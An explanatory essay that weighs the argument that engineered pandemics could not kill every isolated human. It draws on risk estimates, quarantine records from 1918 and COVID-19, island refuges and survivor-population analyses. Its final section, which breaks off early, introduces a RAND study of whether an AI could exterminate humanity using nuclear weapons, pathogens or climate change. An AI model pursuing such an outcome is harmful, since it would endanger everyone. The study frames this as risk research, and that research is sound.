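# Thorstad's objection that engineered pandemics could not reach every isolated human

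## Thorstad's argument and the risk estimates it answers

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. On the blog *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad argues that prominent members of the movement overestimate existential risk. This is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction includes cases where some people survive the initial disaster but later die out. The movement ranks pandemics high among the possible causes, especially engineered pandemics, which are caused by pathogens that people have deliberately altered or made. One objection to the high estimates is that humans live in too many places, some of them very hard to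 reach, for a disease to kill them all.

Thorstad's argument relies on the distinction between a disease that kills everyone and one that kills nearly everyone. The importance of this distinction goes back to a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Pierson and Gibert, the hosts of a bioethics podcast, quote at length in *David Thorstad* (2025). Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expects most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much bigger. Out of 8 billion people, a 99% war would leave 80 million, whose descendants could rebuild and carry on for as long as the species lasts. Killing the last 1% would also prevent all of those descendants from existing.

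Longtermists hold that the most important effects of present actions are those on the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that humanity has over 200,000 years ahead of it if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. By their estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves more lives in expectation than the best present-day charities do. Thorstad accepts much of the moral framework behind this argument and mainly disputes the probabilities. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) expresses sympathy for consequentialism, for maximizing expected value, and for totalism, roughly the view that a world is better the more well-being it contains in total.

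### The estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over about the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, calls the first figure "astoundingly high". But by Thorstad's count, many leading effective altruists put the risk from biological causes by 2100 between 1.0% and 3.3%, so Ord's figure is at the top of a fairly narrow range.

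Two biosecurity researchers arrived at far lower figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried three methods and described all of them as first guesses. One was to report an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The other two were small models:

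- The first model starts from a published risk assessment of laboratory research on potential pandemic pathogens. Scaled up to include deliberate misuse and laboratories outside the United States, it gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a resulting pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics ends in existential catastrophe, which yields between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.
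- The second model extrapolates from the death tolls of past terrorism and war. These follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Extending the curve to events that kill more than 5 billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those lead to extinction, gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year for terrorism and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for biological warfare.

The models' estimates of the risk over a hundred years range from about 1 in 600,000 to about 1 in 7,000. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is between roughly 240 and 20,000 times higher. Thorstad uses this gap but also doubts the models, and argues in Part 12 of the series that they have little credible support. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry instead that the models underestimate the risk, because they rest on historical data and so leave out the spread of new biotechnology, which both researchers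 regard as the main source of future risk.

A third set of numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range forecasting questions, and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters' final median for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 0.01%, and the biorisk experts' was 1%. JWS, a commenter on Thorstad's post, pointed out that the two groups had moved apart, with the superforecasters falling from 0.1% and the domain experts rising from 0.7%. The experts' rise is weak evidence that they changed their minds, because only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the loss of the others could explain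 it.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | About a century | 3.3% |
| Ord, natural pandemics | Existential catastrophe | About a century | 0.01% |
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Extinction, engineered pandemic | By 2100 | 2% |
| The two 2017 models | Existential catastrophe or extinction | 100 years, converted from annual figures | 0.00016% to 0.014% |
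| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, engineered pathogen | By 2100 | 0.01% |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, engineered pathogen | By 2100 | 1% |

Ord's numbers include a permanent collapse that leaves people alive, while the tournament counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction. Under the tournament's definition, a remote community of 4,000 that outlived everyone else would have counted as extinct, even if it was large enough to grow again. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of low-probability events, and that the true values could be higher or lower.

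### From catastrophe to extinction

It helps to split each estimate into two factors. The first is the chance of a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity but from which humanity could recover. The second is the chance that an event which begins this way goes on to kill everybody:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophic pandemic) × P(extinction, given a catastrophic pandemic)

The tournament asked about both extinction and catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 0.8% and the biorisk experts' was 3%, less than a fourfold difference. Dividing the extinction medians by these figures puts the chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction at about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts. This method is crude, and there were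 only seven experts, but most of the hundredfold gap between the groups seems to come from what they expect to happen after a catastrophe has begun.

The argument from isolation is about that second factor. Step by step, it runs:

1. A pandemic causes extinction only if it leaves nobody alive, or too few people to carry on. So its reach (the share of all humans whom the pathogen infects) and its lethality (the share of infected people who die) must both be close to total.
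2. Some people belong to isolated populations, which have little or no contact with the rest of humanity because of geography, choice or protective measures.
3. A pathogen could infect and kill a very large share of humanity without reaching all of these people.
4. Extinction is therefore far less likely than global catastrophe, and evidence that a pandemic could kill billions is only weak evidence that one could kill everyone.

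The first premise is mostly arithmetic. If lethality is the same everywhere, a pandemic with reach R and lethality L leaves N × (1 − R × L) survivors out of a population of N. With 8 billion people and both R and L at 99%, far beyond any pandemic on record, about 159 million people survive. The number of survivors falls below the tournament's threshold of 5,000 only if R × L exceeds 99.99994%. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a million would still leave 8,000 alive. The formula counts only deaths from infection, so it leaves out survivors who later die because food supplies or medical care have collapsed.

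The second premise is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third, and "far less likely" in the conclusion could mean ten times less likely or ten thousand times. The difference matters in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, where the final estimates are directly proportional to the second factor. One model sets that factor at 1 in 10,000 for any global pandemic that starts from laboratory research, and the other sets it at 1 in 10 for events that kill more than 5 billion people. Both values are assumptions, and the researchers call the first "somewhat arbitrary".

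Thorstad's own wording is looser than the numbered version. Speaking to Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad notes that only one mammal species, a rat on a single island, is known to have died out from a pandemic, and then briefly lists what makes humans harder to kill: there are more of us, we are "spread out", we can think about the problem and make vaccines, and some of us can board nuclear submarines. Millett and Snyder-Beattie state the premise about remote people more explicitly, attributing it to a sceptic who says that an extinction-level disease "would need to spread worldwide to remote populations" and overcome natural resistance and medical countermeasures. They agree that such considerations suggest a very small risk, but argue that extinction is still possible because disease has ended other species and nearly wiped out some human groups, and because deliberately designed pathogens might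 escape limits that evolution places on natural ones.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad has many other grounds for doubt. Parts 9 to 11 of "Exaggerating the risks", the blog series in which Part 13 appears, gave about a dozen, and Thorstad recalls several of them in Part 13:

- European civilization faltered and then recovered after plagues that killed between a quarter and a half of the people in a region.
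- Disease has very rarely ended a mammal species.
- Simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.
- The Soviet biological weapons programme, by one specialist's reading of the incomplete record, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.
- Engineering a pathogen that could cause an existential catastrophe would be extremely difficult.

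Most of these points make extinction less likely by making a global catastrophe less likely. Isolation, if it protects people at all, does so after vaccines and public health measures have failed. It can therefore prevent extinction even when a global catastrophe occurs, whereas a good record of disease control only suggests that such a catastrophe is less likely.

Thorstad concludes from the whole list that Ord owes readers "especially detailed and strong arguments", and in Part 13 looks for them in Ord's chapter. Ord thinks the fossil record makes a strong case against a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics, and places most of the remaining risk in a permanent collapse of civilization. Thorstad welcomes this concession but finds no argument for the figure of 1 in 10,000. On engineered pandemics, Ord describes laboratory escapes, state weapons programmes and the growing number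 of people with access to biotechnology. Thorstad grants most of these facts but cannot find the step that leads from them to 1 in 30. The escapes that worry Ord involve pandemics on the scale of the 1918 influenza or worse. Thorstad notes that a thousand-page risk assessment for the US government models at most 80 million deaths, 1% of the present world population.

Steven Byrnes, a reader of the post, objected that amateur biology in 2023 and Soviet weapons work in 1985 are weak evidence of what people will be able to do in 2085, which falls within the period Ord's estimate covers. Vasco Grilo, who had cross-posted the piece, replied that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is not obvious. That seems fair, but the historical grounds are still weaker than Thorstad's list suggests. Byrnes's objection weakens the isolation argument less, because that argument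 depends on where people live and how they mix as well as on the state of biotechnology.

The other objection, from a commenter called calebp, was that Thorstad labels Ord's number extreme without offering a rival estimate, though calebp found the post more reasonable on rereading. Thorstad later told Pierson and Gibert that by an "extraordinary" claim he means an implausible one, and that "all of the disagreement is about priors", the probabilities people start with before they look at the evidence. If so, placing the burden of proof on Ord will mainly persuade people who already found 1 in 30 implausible. People who didn't can still assess a proposed mechanism that would keep some people alive.

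### Withheld reasons and missing experts

Thorstad says the other side lacks detailed arguments because its members will not share them. When he presses effective altruists for the case that a pandemic could be existentially catastrophic, they answer that it is an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. He says he once asked a very senior figure why they did not take the worry to the CIA, and got no response.

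People inside the movement have made similar complaints. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write that the cry of "Info hazard!" "shuts down discussion by fiat". *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post with the alternative title "Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack", names information hazards as a major obstacle to acquiring and evaluating knowledge in the field. The biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* disagree about the remedy. Some want less secrecy so that more people can work on the problems, while others stress handling information sensitively.

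The secrecy has a reasonable motive, but outsiders have no reason to raise their estimates because of arguments that nobody will state. The lack of a public argument is also weaker evidence than usual that no good argument exists, since people who had one might well keep quiet. The tournament had the same problem. Williams explains that its organizers kept the extinction questions out of the main event because of information hazards. They asked for numbers alone in separate surveys, so the experts' 1% comes without any written reasoning, and readers cannot tell whether the experts thought isolated people would die too or never considered them.

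Thorstad also appeals to expert opinion, but this part of his case is weaker. In Part 13, he writes that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's claim. A commenter, ClimateDoc, checked Part 10 for these experts and found two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four that one of those authors had convened. Thorstad replied that he took the claim to be uncontroversial, and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to back it up. Laas's opinion is relevant, since he has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on the biological advisory board of an EU member state, but he is only one expert. He had already written that he could not see the risk coming anywhere near 1% by 2100, unless the countermeasures industry itself spread dangerous agents and facilities.

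JWS, who described themselves as a fan of Thorstad's work, made the criticism more strongly. Part 11 had cited the fall in the superforecasters' estimate but left out the rise in the domain experts' estimate. JWS also argued that if those experts estimate 1% and Ord estimates 3.3%, "deep scepticism" is a poor description of the difference.

Thorstad quotes Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who say that a bioterrorist attack would most likely be crude and would kill far fewer people than in popular scenarios. This is compatible with Ord's estimate, because the risk he describes comes from an unlikely attack rather than a typical one.

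The tournament does not settle the matter in Ord's favour either. The biorisk group included eight graduate students, and the organizers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. According to the tournament report, as quoted by Grilo, about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Neither side has a representative survey of people who work on infectious disease or biological weapons. Thorstad may be right about what most of them think, but he has not shown it, and the case for doubting Ord is stronger without the claim.

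### What a lower estimate would change

In the 2025 interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19, when few others did, and says they are right that the world has again failed to prepare. He objects to how highly longtermists rank pandemic prevention among other causes. He says they want to prevent pandemics less to save the millions who might die than to protect the whole future of humanity. Without the claim about extinction, pandemic prevention is still worth doing, but its value may drop so far that preventing malaria is the higher priority.

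Millett and Snyder-Beattie's risk estimates are already low, yet they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Even on their most conservative models, they find that reducing the risk of extinction can be more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity work once future generations count. In the interview, Thorstad recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years amounts to about 10¹⁶ human lives. Raising the chance of that future by one in a hundred million is then worth 10⁸ lives. With stakes this large, lowering the estimated probability of extinction by a factor of a hundred, or even a thousand, need not change the ranking.

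Thorstad responds by challenging several parts of the calculation at once, a strategy he calls "shedding zeros". He argues that future populations will probably be much smaller than longtermists assume, and that lasting for a billion years would require a very low risk in every century, not just this one. In October 2025 he said on the podcast Into AI Safety that his planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, will combine many such challenges, none of them meant to be decisive alone. A lower probability of extinction from pandemics would remove a few more zeros, and how many depends largely on how well isolation protects people.

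## Isolated people in past epidemics, and how many survivors would be enough

Isolation can prevent extinction even if it fails to protect most remote communities, as long as it protects enough people somewhere. Heavy losses on many islands therefore matter less here than whether a few places escaped, and whether they escaped for reasons that would still hold in a much worse pandemic.

### The 1918 influenza

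The best evidence for the objection comes from the South Pacific. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared islands by how they treated arriving ships. Four jurisdictions had strict quarantine and in practice observed all passengers and crew for five to seven days. Fiji and Tahiti had partial quarantine and let people without symptoms land immediately.

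| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Continental Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The contrast was starkest between American Samoa, which had about 8,000 people and recorded no influenza deaths, and Western Samoa, which lost 19% to 22% of its population, the highest death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic. Quarantine does not explain every difference in the table, though. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still had a far lower death rate than Fiji, so wealth, crowding and earlier exposure to similar viruses may also have mattered.

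Strict quarantine mostly delayed influenza rather than keeping it out for good. The virus reached continental Australia in January 1919, Tasmania that August, American Samoa in 1920 and New Caledonia in 1921. It killed fewer people when it came late, possibly because it had weakened, but McLeod and colleagues found little good data for that or any other explanation. The only area they could identify in the region with no reported arrival by 1922 was the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. They infer that quarantine, not remoteness, protected the four successful jurisdictions. This is a problem for the isolation argument, because it means that distance alone protected almost nobody in the South Pacific and that people had to see the danger coming and act on it.

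According to *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from the 1918 influenza pandemic, most countries' maritime quarantines failed because the virus had already arrived or because infected travellers without symptoms got through.

*Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) uses newspapers, archives and death certificates to trace how 14 Alaskan communities responded to the pandemic. Eight escaped the first wave by restricting travel, in many cases with armed guards on the trails. Fairbanks, a town of about 3,500, kept this up for 80 days. The Native villages of White Mountain, Elim and Chignik protected themselves with voluntary quarantines. Cape Nome lifted its quarantine within days because nobody off the last steamship looked ill, and 334 people died, 8.5% of the population. The study stops in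 early 1919 because records of later measures are lacking, so it doesn't show whether the eight communities stayed free of influenza through the two later waves.

When disease did reach isolated people, it often killed many of them. Some Alaskan communities lost more than 90% of their people in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Alaska Natives were less than half of the territory's population but 83% of its recorded deaths from 1918 to 1920, according to *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*. *Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century* (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2012) cites a review in which Indigenous death rates were 7 to 190 times European ones in parts of Alaska, and 8 to 129 times in Labrador. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* describes first epidemics of measles that killed up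 to a quarter of an island's population, partly because so many adults fell ill at once that few could nurse the others.

The people a disease reaches last may be the most likely to die of it, which complicates estimating deaths by multiplying the disease's reach by its lethality. But the 1918 influenza killed 38% of people in even the worst-hit region of Alaska, and there is no record of it coming close to killing everyone it infected across a whole country.

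### Closed borders in the age of air travel

By 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concluded that timely quarantine had become unrealistic for most of them. This proved too pessimistic during COVID-19, when countries in Oceania kept their borders at the strictest level for a median of 768 days.

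In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared 193 jurisdictions by excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and other jurisdictions averaged 194.3. Five governments had openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Their jurisdictions averaged −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 166.5 for all the others. Among the poorest third of islands, those with long border closures averaged 12.2 and those with shorter closures averaged 152.6.

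These averages are weaker evidence for long closures than they appear. The nine islands that never closed completely also did well, averaging 27.5. When Boyd and colleagues controlled for government corruption in the 19 islands with data on it, the apparent benefit of long closures was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that good government explains part of the result. The six Oceanian countries with the longest closures all have an excess mortality of exactly 0.0, which looks more like an assumption in the underlying estimates than a measurement.

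New Zealand's figures are more reliable. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024) puts deaths below the expected number for 2020–21 and only 0.7% above it for 2020–23, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The virus eventually spread there, but only after it had done most of its damage elsewhere.

Some researchers had already asked which islands could serve as refuges to keep part of humanity alive through a global catastrophe. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, scoring each from 0 to 1 on nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.68, Iceland 0.64, and every other country below 0.50, according to ScienceAlert. The University of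 Otago says Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs. An update with 14 indices, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021), again gave Australia 0.71 and lowered New Zealand to 0.64.

Boyd and Wilson left out small islands because they wanted places that could rebuild a technological civilization, which is a much higher bar than avoiding extinction. Their 2020 ranking also didn't account for how fast a country could close its borders. Iceland ranked third, but it never really closed to European tourists during COVID-19, and by January 2022 there had been an estimated 73 infections for every 100 people. Its government might well have chosen differently if the disease had been far deadlier. Still, a high score means only that a country would make a suitable refuge if someone decided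 to use it as one.

Places that aren't islands can also serve as refuges. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) studied Western Australia and China, which both kept COVID-19 rare for nearly two years. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had 0.34 official deaths per 100,000 people and China had 0.39, compared with 255 in the United States. Outside observers suspect that China under-reported deaths, but Baum and Adams still think it kept the virus rare. Western Australia is a remote, democratic mining state, while China is an authoritarian country with more than a billion people and the world's longest land border. But both had strong central control and a public motivated to keep the virus out, and they kept trading with the rest of the world.

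Omicron, a far more infectious variant, then emerged. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after most of its people had been vaccinated. China still contained the virus, but in Shanghai this took a lockdown so strict that food ran short. Baum and Adams concluded that refuges may not be viable against anything as infectious as Omicron, unless perhaps they cut off all contact with outsiders. A deadlier disease would give people more reason to accept that isolation, but if it got in, it could also disable the workers who keep a refuge running.

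Both pandemics give conditional support to the isolation argument's third premise, that a very deadly pathogen could still miss some people. Closed borders worked when governments had warning, and they had to work only until the disease weakened or a vaccine arrived. Neither pandemic tested whether closed borders would keep working if the disease stayed deadly and no vaccine came.

### People who are already cut off

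Some people would already be isolated and would not need a warning. Murphy (2021), in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, lists government bunkers, private shelters, submarine crews (the "sardines" of the title) and between 100 and 200 uncontacted peoples. The list comes from a paper by Nick Beckstead, who doubted that building new refuges was a good investment when so many shelters already existed. Murphy argues that an engineered pandemic might kill billions, but that it is "extremely unlikely" that fewer than a few hundred or a few thousand people in such places would survive, and that their descendants could repopulate the Earth over many generations.

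Murphy wrote as a longtermist who wanted to rank risks, and disclaimed any expertise in biotechnology. Murphy did not rule out unfamiliar biological risks that would work differently, such as contamination of the world's food. ASB, a commenter who works on biosecurity, agreed that the question matters for priorities.

The main advantage of this version is that it doesn't depend on anyone closing a border in time. Its weakness is that Murphy counts on as few as several hundred people, while refuge islands hold hundreds of thousands or millions.

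### What animal extinctions add

Animals provide a longer record than human epidemics do. In a 2006 review, Smith, Sax and Lafferty could attribute only 31 of 833 known extinctions of animals and plants to infectious disease. The true share is probably higher, because disease is hard to detect once a species has gone and often acts together with other pressures such as habitat loss. Extinctions from disease should also be rare because, as a disease kills its hosts, the remaining ones meet less often, and in simple models the infection dies out before the last host does.

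Amphibians are the largest exception to that reasoning. A single fungal disease has wiped out more than 70 amphibian species, on continents as well as islands, partly because hardier species carry it without dying.

The best case among mammals is still the one Thorstad mentions, a rat that lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. It vanished within about a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. Biologists had long suspected that the cause was a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, carried by the black rats' fleas. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical mammal extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, tested this idea with ancient DNA from museum specimens collected between 1888 and 1908. They found the parasite's DNA in black rats and in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in native rats collected earlier. They found no sign that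 the native species had disappeared by interbreeding with the black rats.

This is good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about cause, because nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to an extinct rat, and the black rats may have done harm in other ways. Even if disease was the whole cause, the case would be weak evidence about humans. The entire species lived on one small island, with no population elsewhere that could survive by luck, and another species there kept re-exposing it to the parasite. The parasite could therefore reach nearly every rat of the species from the start, whereas the isolation argument denies that a pandemic could reach nearly every human.

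Like the fossil record, these cases involve natural diseases, so they are weaker evidence about engineered ones.

### How many people would be enough

Even if isolation lets some people survive, there must be enough of them for the population to recover. The minimum viable population is the smallest number of survivors likely to persist and grow again. Luisa Rodriguez, in an analysis funded by the Forethought Foundation, estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. Even a smaller group might recover. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases as a result.

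The genetic requirement is therefore easy to meet, and staying alive is the harder problem. Rodriguez's most extreme case is a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99% of humanity, wrecks infrastructure and temporarily cools the climate. About 800,000 people survive, and Rodriguez considers three ways they might still die out.

- **Scattering.** If the survivors lived in bands of ten, every band would be too small to last alone. With an even spread over the land, a band of ten would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, and a group of 100 an area like the San Francisco Bay Area. This assumes that people are looking for each other and ignores mountains and oceans.
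- **Hunger.** Leftover supplies could in theory feed so few people for at least 50 years. Much of the food would spoil sooner, but Rodriguez expects it to last several years or decades, long enough for people to learn to farm, fish and hunt.
- **Later shocks.** Droughts, storms and new outbreaks would probably cut the population to tens of thousands, but they would not strike every region at once.

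Rodriguez then asks how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. If there are n groups, and each has the same independent probability p of dying out, then

P(extinction) = pⁿ

With 800 groups of 1,000 people and a 99% chance that any given group dies out, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it rises to 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic for groups of that size and puts it at 90% at most. At 90%, the chance that all 80 groups die out is about 1 in 5,000.

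The argument's weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If some common cause has a 5% chance of killing every group, the probability of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Distance makes the groups' fates fairly independent after a nuclear war, but after a pandemic the disease could be the common cause if it were still circulating.

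Rodriguez concludes that extinction is "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 survivors and becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are judgments from a few hours of research, which Rodriguez calls a first step. As a rough comparison, the refuges of Tasmania and Iceland have about 540,000 and 364,000 people. Every country in Boyd and Wilson's ranking has at least three times 80,000 people, so one successful refuge would probably be enough to prevent extinction. Its people would also start with their families, farms and government intact, unlike the survivors in Rodriguez's case.

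Murphy's few hundred or few thousand people fall below the range, as do the 5,000 survivors that the forecasting tournament used as its threshold. With so few survivors, Rodriguez would expect extinction more often than not. That may be too pessimistic for peoples who already live without outside supplies, since much of Rodriguez's concern about small numbers comes from the difficulty of growing food. The Franklin expedition, which Rodriguez discusses, lost more than 100 well-equipped explorers in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia.

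Rodriguez's two main uncertainties are that later shocks might be more frequent or severe than the analysis assumes, and that surviving groups might deliberately avoid each other, perhaps for fear of infection, and so stay too small to last. Rodriguez expects some avoidance for months or years but thinks it very unlikely that thousands of groups would keep it up for a generation, because the disease would die out and larger communities have obvious advantages. This worry, too, depends on how the survivors are distributed. An island of several hundred thousand people can keep outsiders away indefinitely, but a group of ten has to find strangers and trust them while its members are still young enough to have children.

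## The reply from several pathogens at once and AI-assisted design

Defenders of higher risk estimates have two reasons to think that a deliberate attacker might do much worse than the 1918 influenza or COVID-19, which nobody aimed at the people who escaped them. First, an attacker could use several diseases, so people who would have survived one may die of another. Second, future technology may remove the limits that held back past weapons programmes, in which case the failures of those programmes are a poor guide to what people could do later this century.

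### Past attacks as evidence

Thorstad reports that experts find little empirical support for alarm about amateur biology. Steven Byrnes objects that the biology of 2023 cannot settle what will be possible in 2085. He adds that experts would find little empirical support today even if amateur biology were certain to be extremely dangerous by then. Vasco Grilo thinks present evidence can still help. For example, one could check how the number of laboratory accidents has changed as DNA sequencing has become cheaper, and extrapolate. Grilo expects the risk to rise but finds Ord's 3% estimate ad hoc.

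Byrnes has a similar complaint about Thorstad's use of COVID-19. Thorstad doubts that 10,000 repeats of that pandemic would include even one existential catastrophe. Byrnes would rather imagine 10,000 different pandemics and ask how many would kill more than half, or more than 90%, of the people they infect. This seems like the right method, since the risk comes from the worst cases, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know the answer.

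Jeff Kaufman works on detecting engineered pandemics early. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), he writes that although the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, in 2001, he thinks we are heading for a future in which such an attack could kill everyone. The knowledge and resources an attacker needs keep falling, and Kaufman expects this to change who the attackers are. Past terrorists mostly used fear as a political tool. Someone who wanted humanity to end would have no use for a small attack, so they would be missing from the historical record until a very large one became possible.

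Kaufman's argument is a good reason not to treat five deaths as a forecast, but it doesn't include a probability. Kaufman also moves quickly from a falling barrier to "a globally catastrophic pandemic" to a falling barrier to extinction. The isolation argument is about the gap between the two outcomes, since a pandemic could be globally catastrophic without reaching every isolated human.

Thorstad finds a similar gap in Ord's chapter. Ord asks what will happen once groups like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out lethal chemical attacks in the 1990s, are able to create a global pandemic. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and says that motive is beside the point anyway, because Ord needs to show that biotechnology will provide the means to do it. Ord also suggests that states might build a pandemic weapon as a deterrent. Thorstad answers that nuclear weapons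 already give them a much more targeted one.

There has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, according to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. According to the same article, the people who understand the risks best work in laboratories, government and national security, rarely write about the risks in public, and worry less than the public debate suggests. If so, Thorstad may be right about expert opinion after all, but these experts' views are hard to check because they rarely publish them.

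### What further pathogens add

A hypothetical calculation can illustrate how much several diseases could change the number of survivors, though its figures describe no real pathogen. By the earlier formula, a disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 of 8 billion people alive, as many as in Rodriguez's most extreme case.

Now suppose that several pathogens reach the same people, and that surviving one has no effect on the chance of surviving the next. The combined lethality of k pathogens is then

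L = 1 − (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₖ)

If each pathogen kills 99% of the people it infects, the numbers of survivors are:

| Pathogens | Reach 100% | Reach 99.999% | Reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 million | 80.1 million | 159 million |
| Two | 800,000 | 880,000 | 80.8 million |
| Three | 8,000 | 88,000 | 80.0 million |
| No limit on the number | 0 | 80,000 | 80 million |

If the pathogens reach everyone, the reply works well. Each further pathogen divides the number of survivors by 100, and three of them leave so few people that Rodriguez would expect extinction more often than not. If the pathogens don't reach everyone, the number of survivors can't fall below population × (1 − reach), however many pathogens there are. At 99% reach, the third pathogen makes almost no difference, because nearly everyone still alive has avoided infection by any of them.

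Different pathogens could miss different people, but the groups they missed would overlap heavily, because a closed border or a thousand kilometres of ocean tends to keep out every disease that travels with people. If the groups were random and two pathogens each missed 1% of humanity, only 1 person in 10,000 would escape both, or 800,000 in all. Several pathogens would still be harder to keep out than one, because a quarantine would have to stop them all, and several of the quarantines of 1918 only delayed a single virus.

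The lethality figures also depend on independence. Strictly,

P(surviving both) = P(surviving the first) × P(surviving the second, given survival of the first)

The table assumes that the last term is 1%, the same as for anyone else. If people who survive the first disease tend to be healthier or better cared for, the term might be 10%, and two pathogens with full reach would leave 8 million people instead of 800,000. If the first disease weakens its survivors or kills those who would have nursed them, the term could be below 1%. People who have seen the first disease may also cut themselves off before the next one arrives. Nobody has data on any of this at such extremes, so the table's left-hand column could be far off in either direction. The minimum set by reach assumes only that people whom no pathogen infects stay alive.

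### The RAND study

An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would therefore also have to kill the people the diseases missed. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon studied whether an AI could do this.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains how the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". The team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, which is close to Thorstad's reasoning. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

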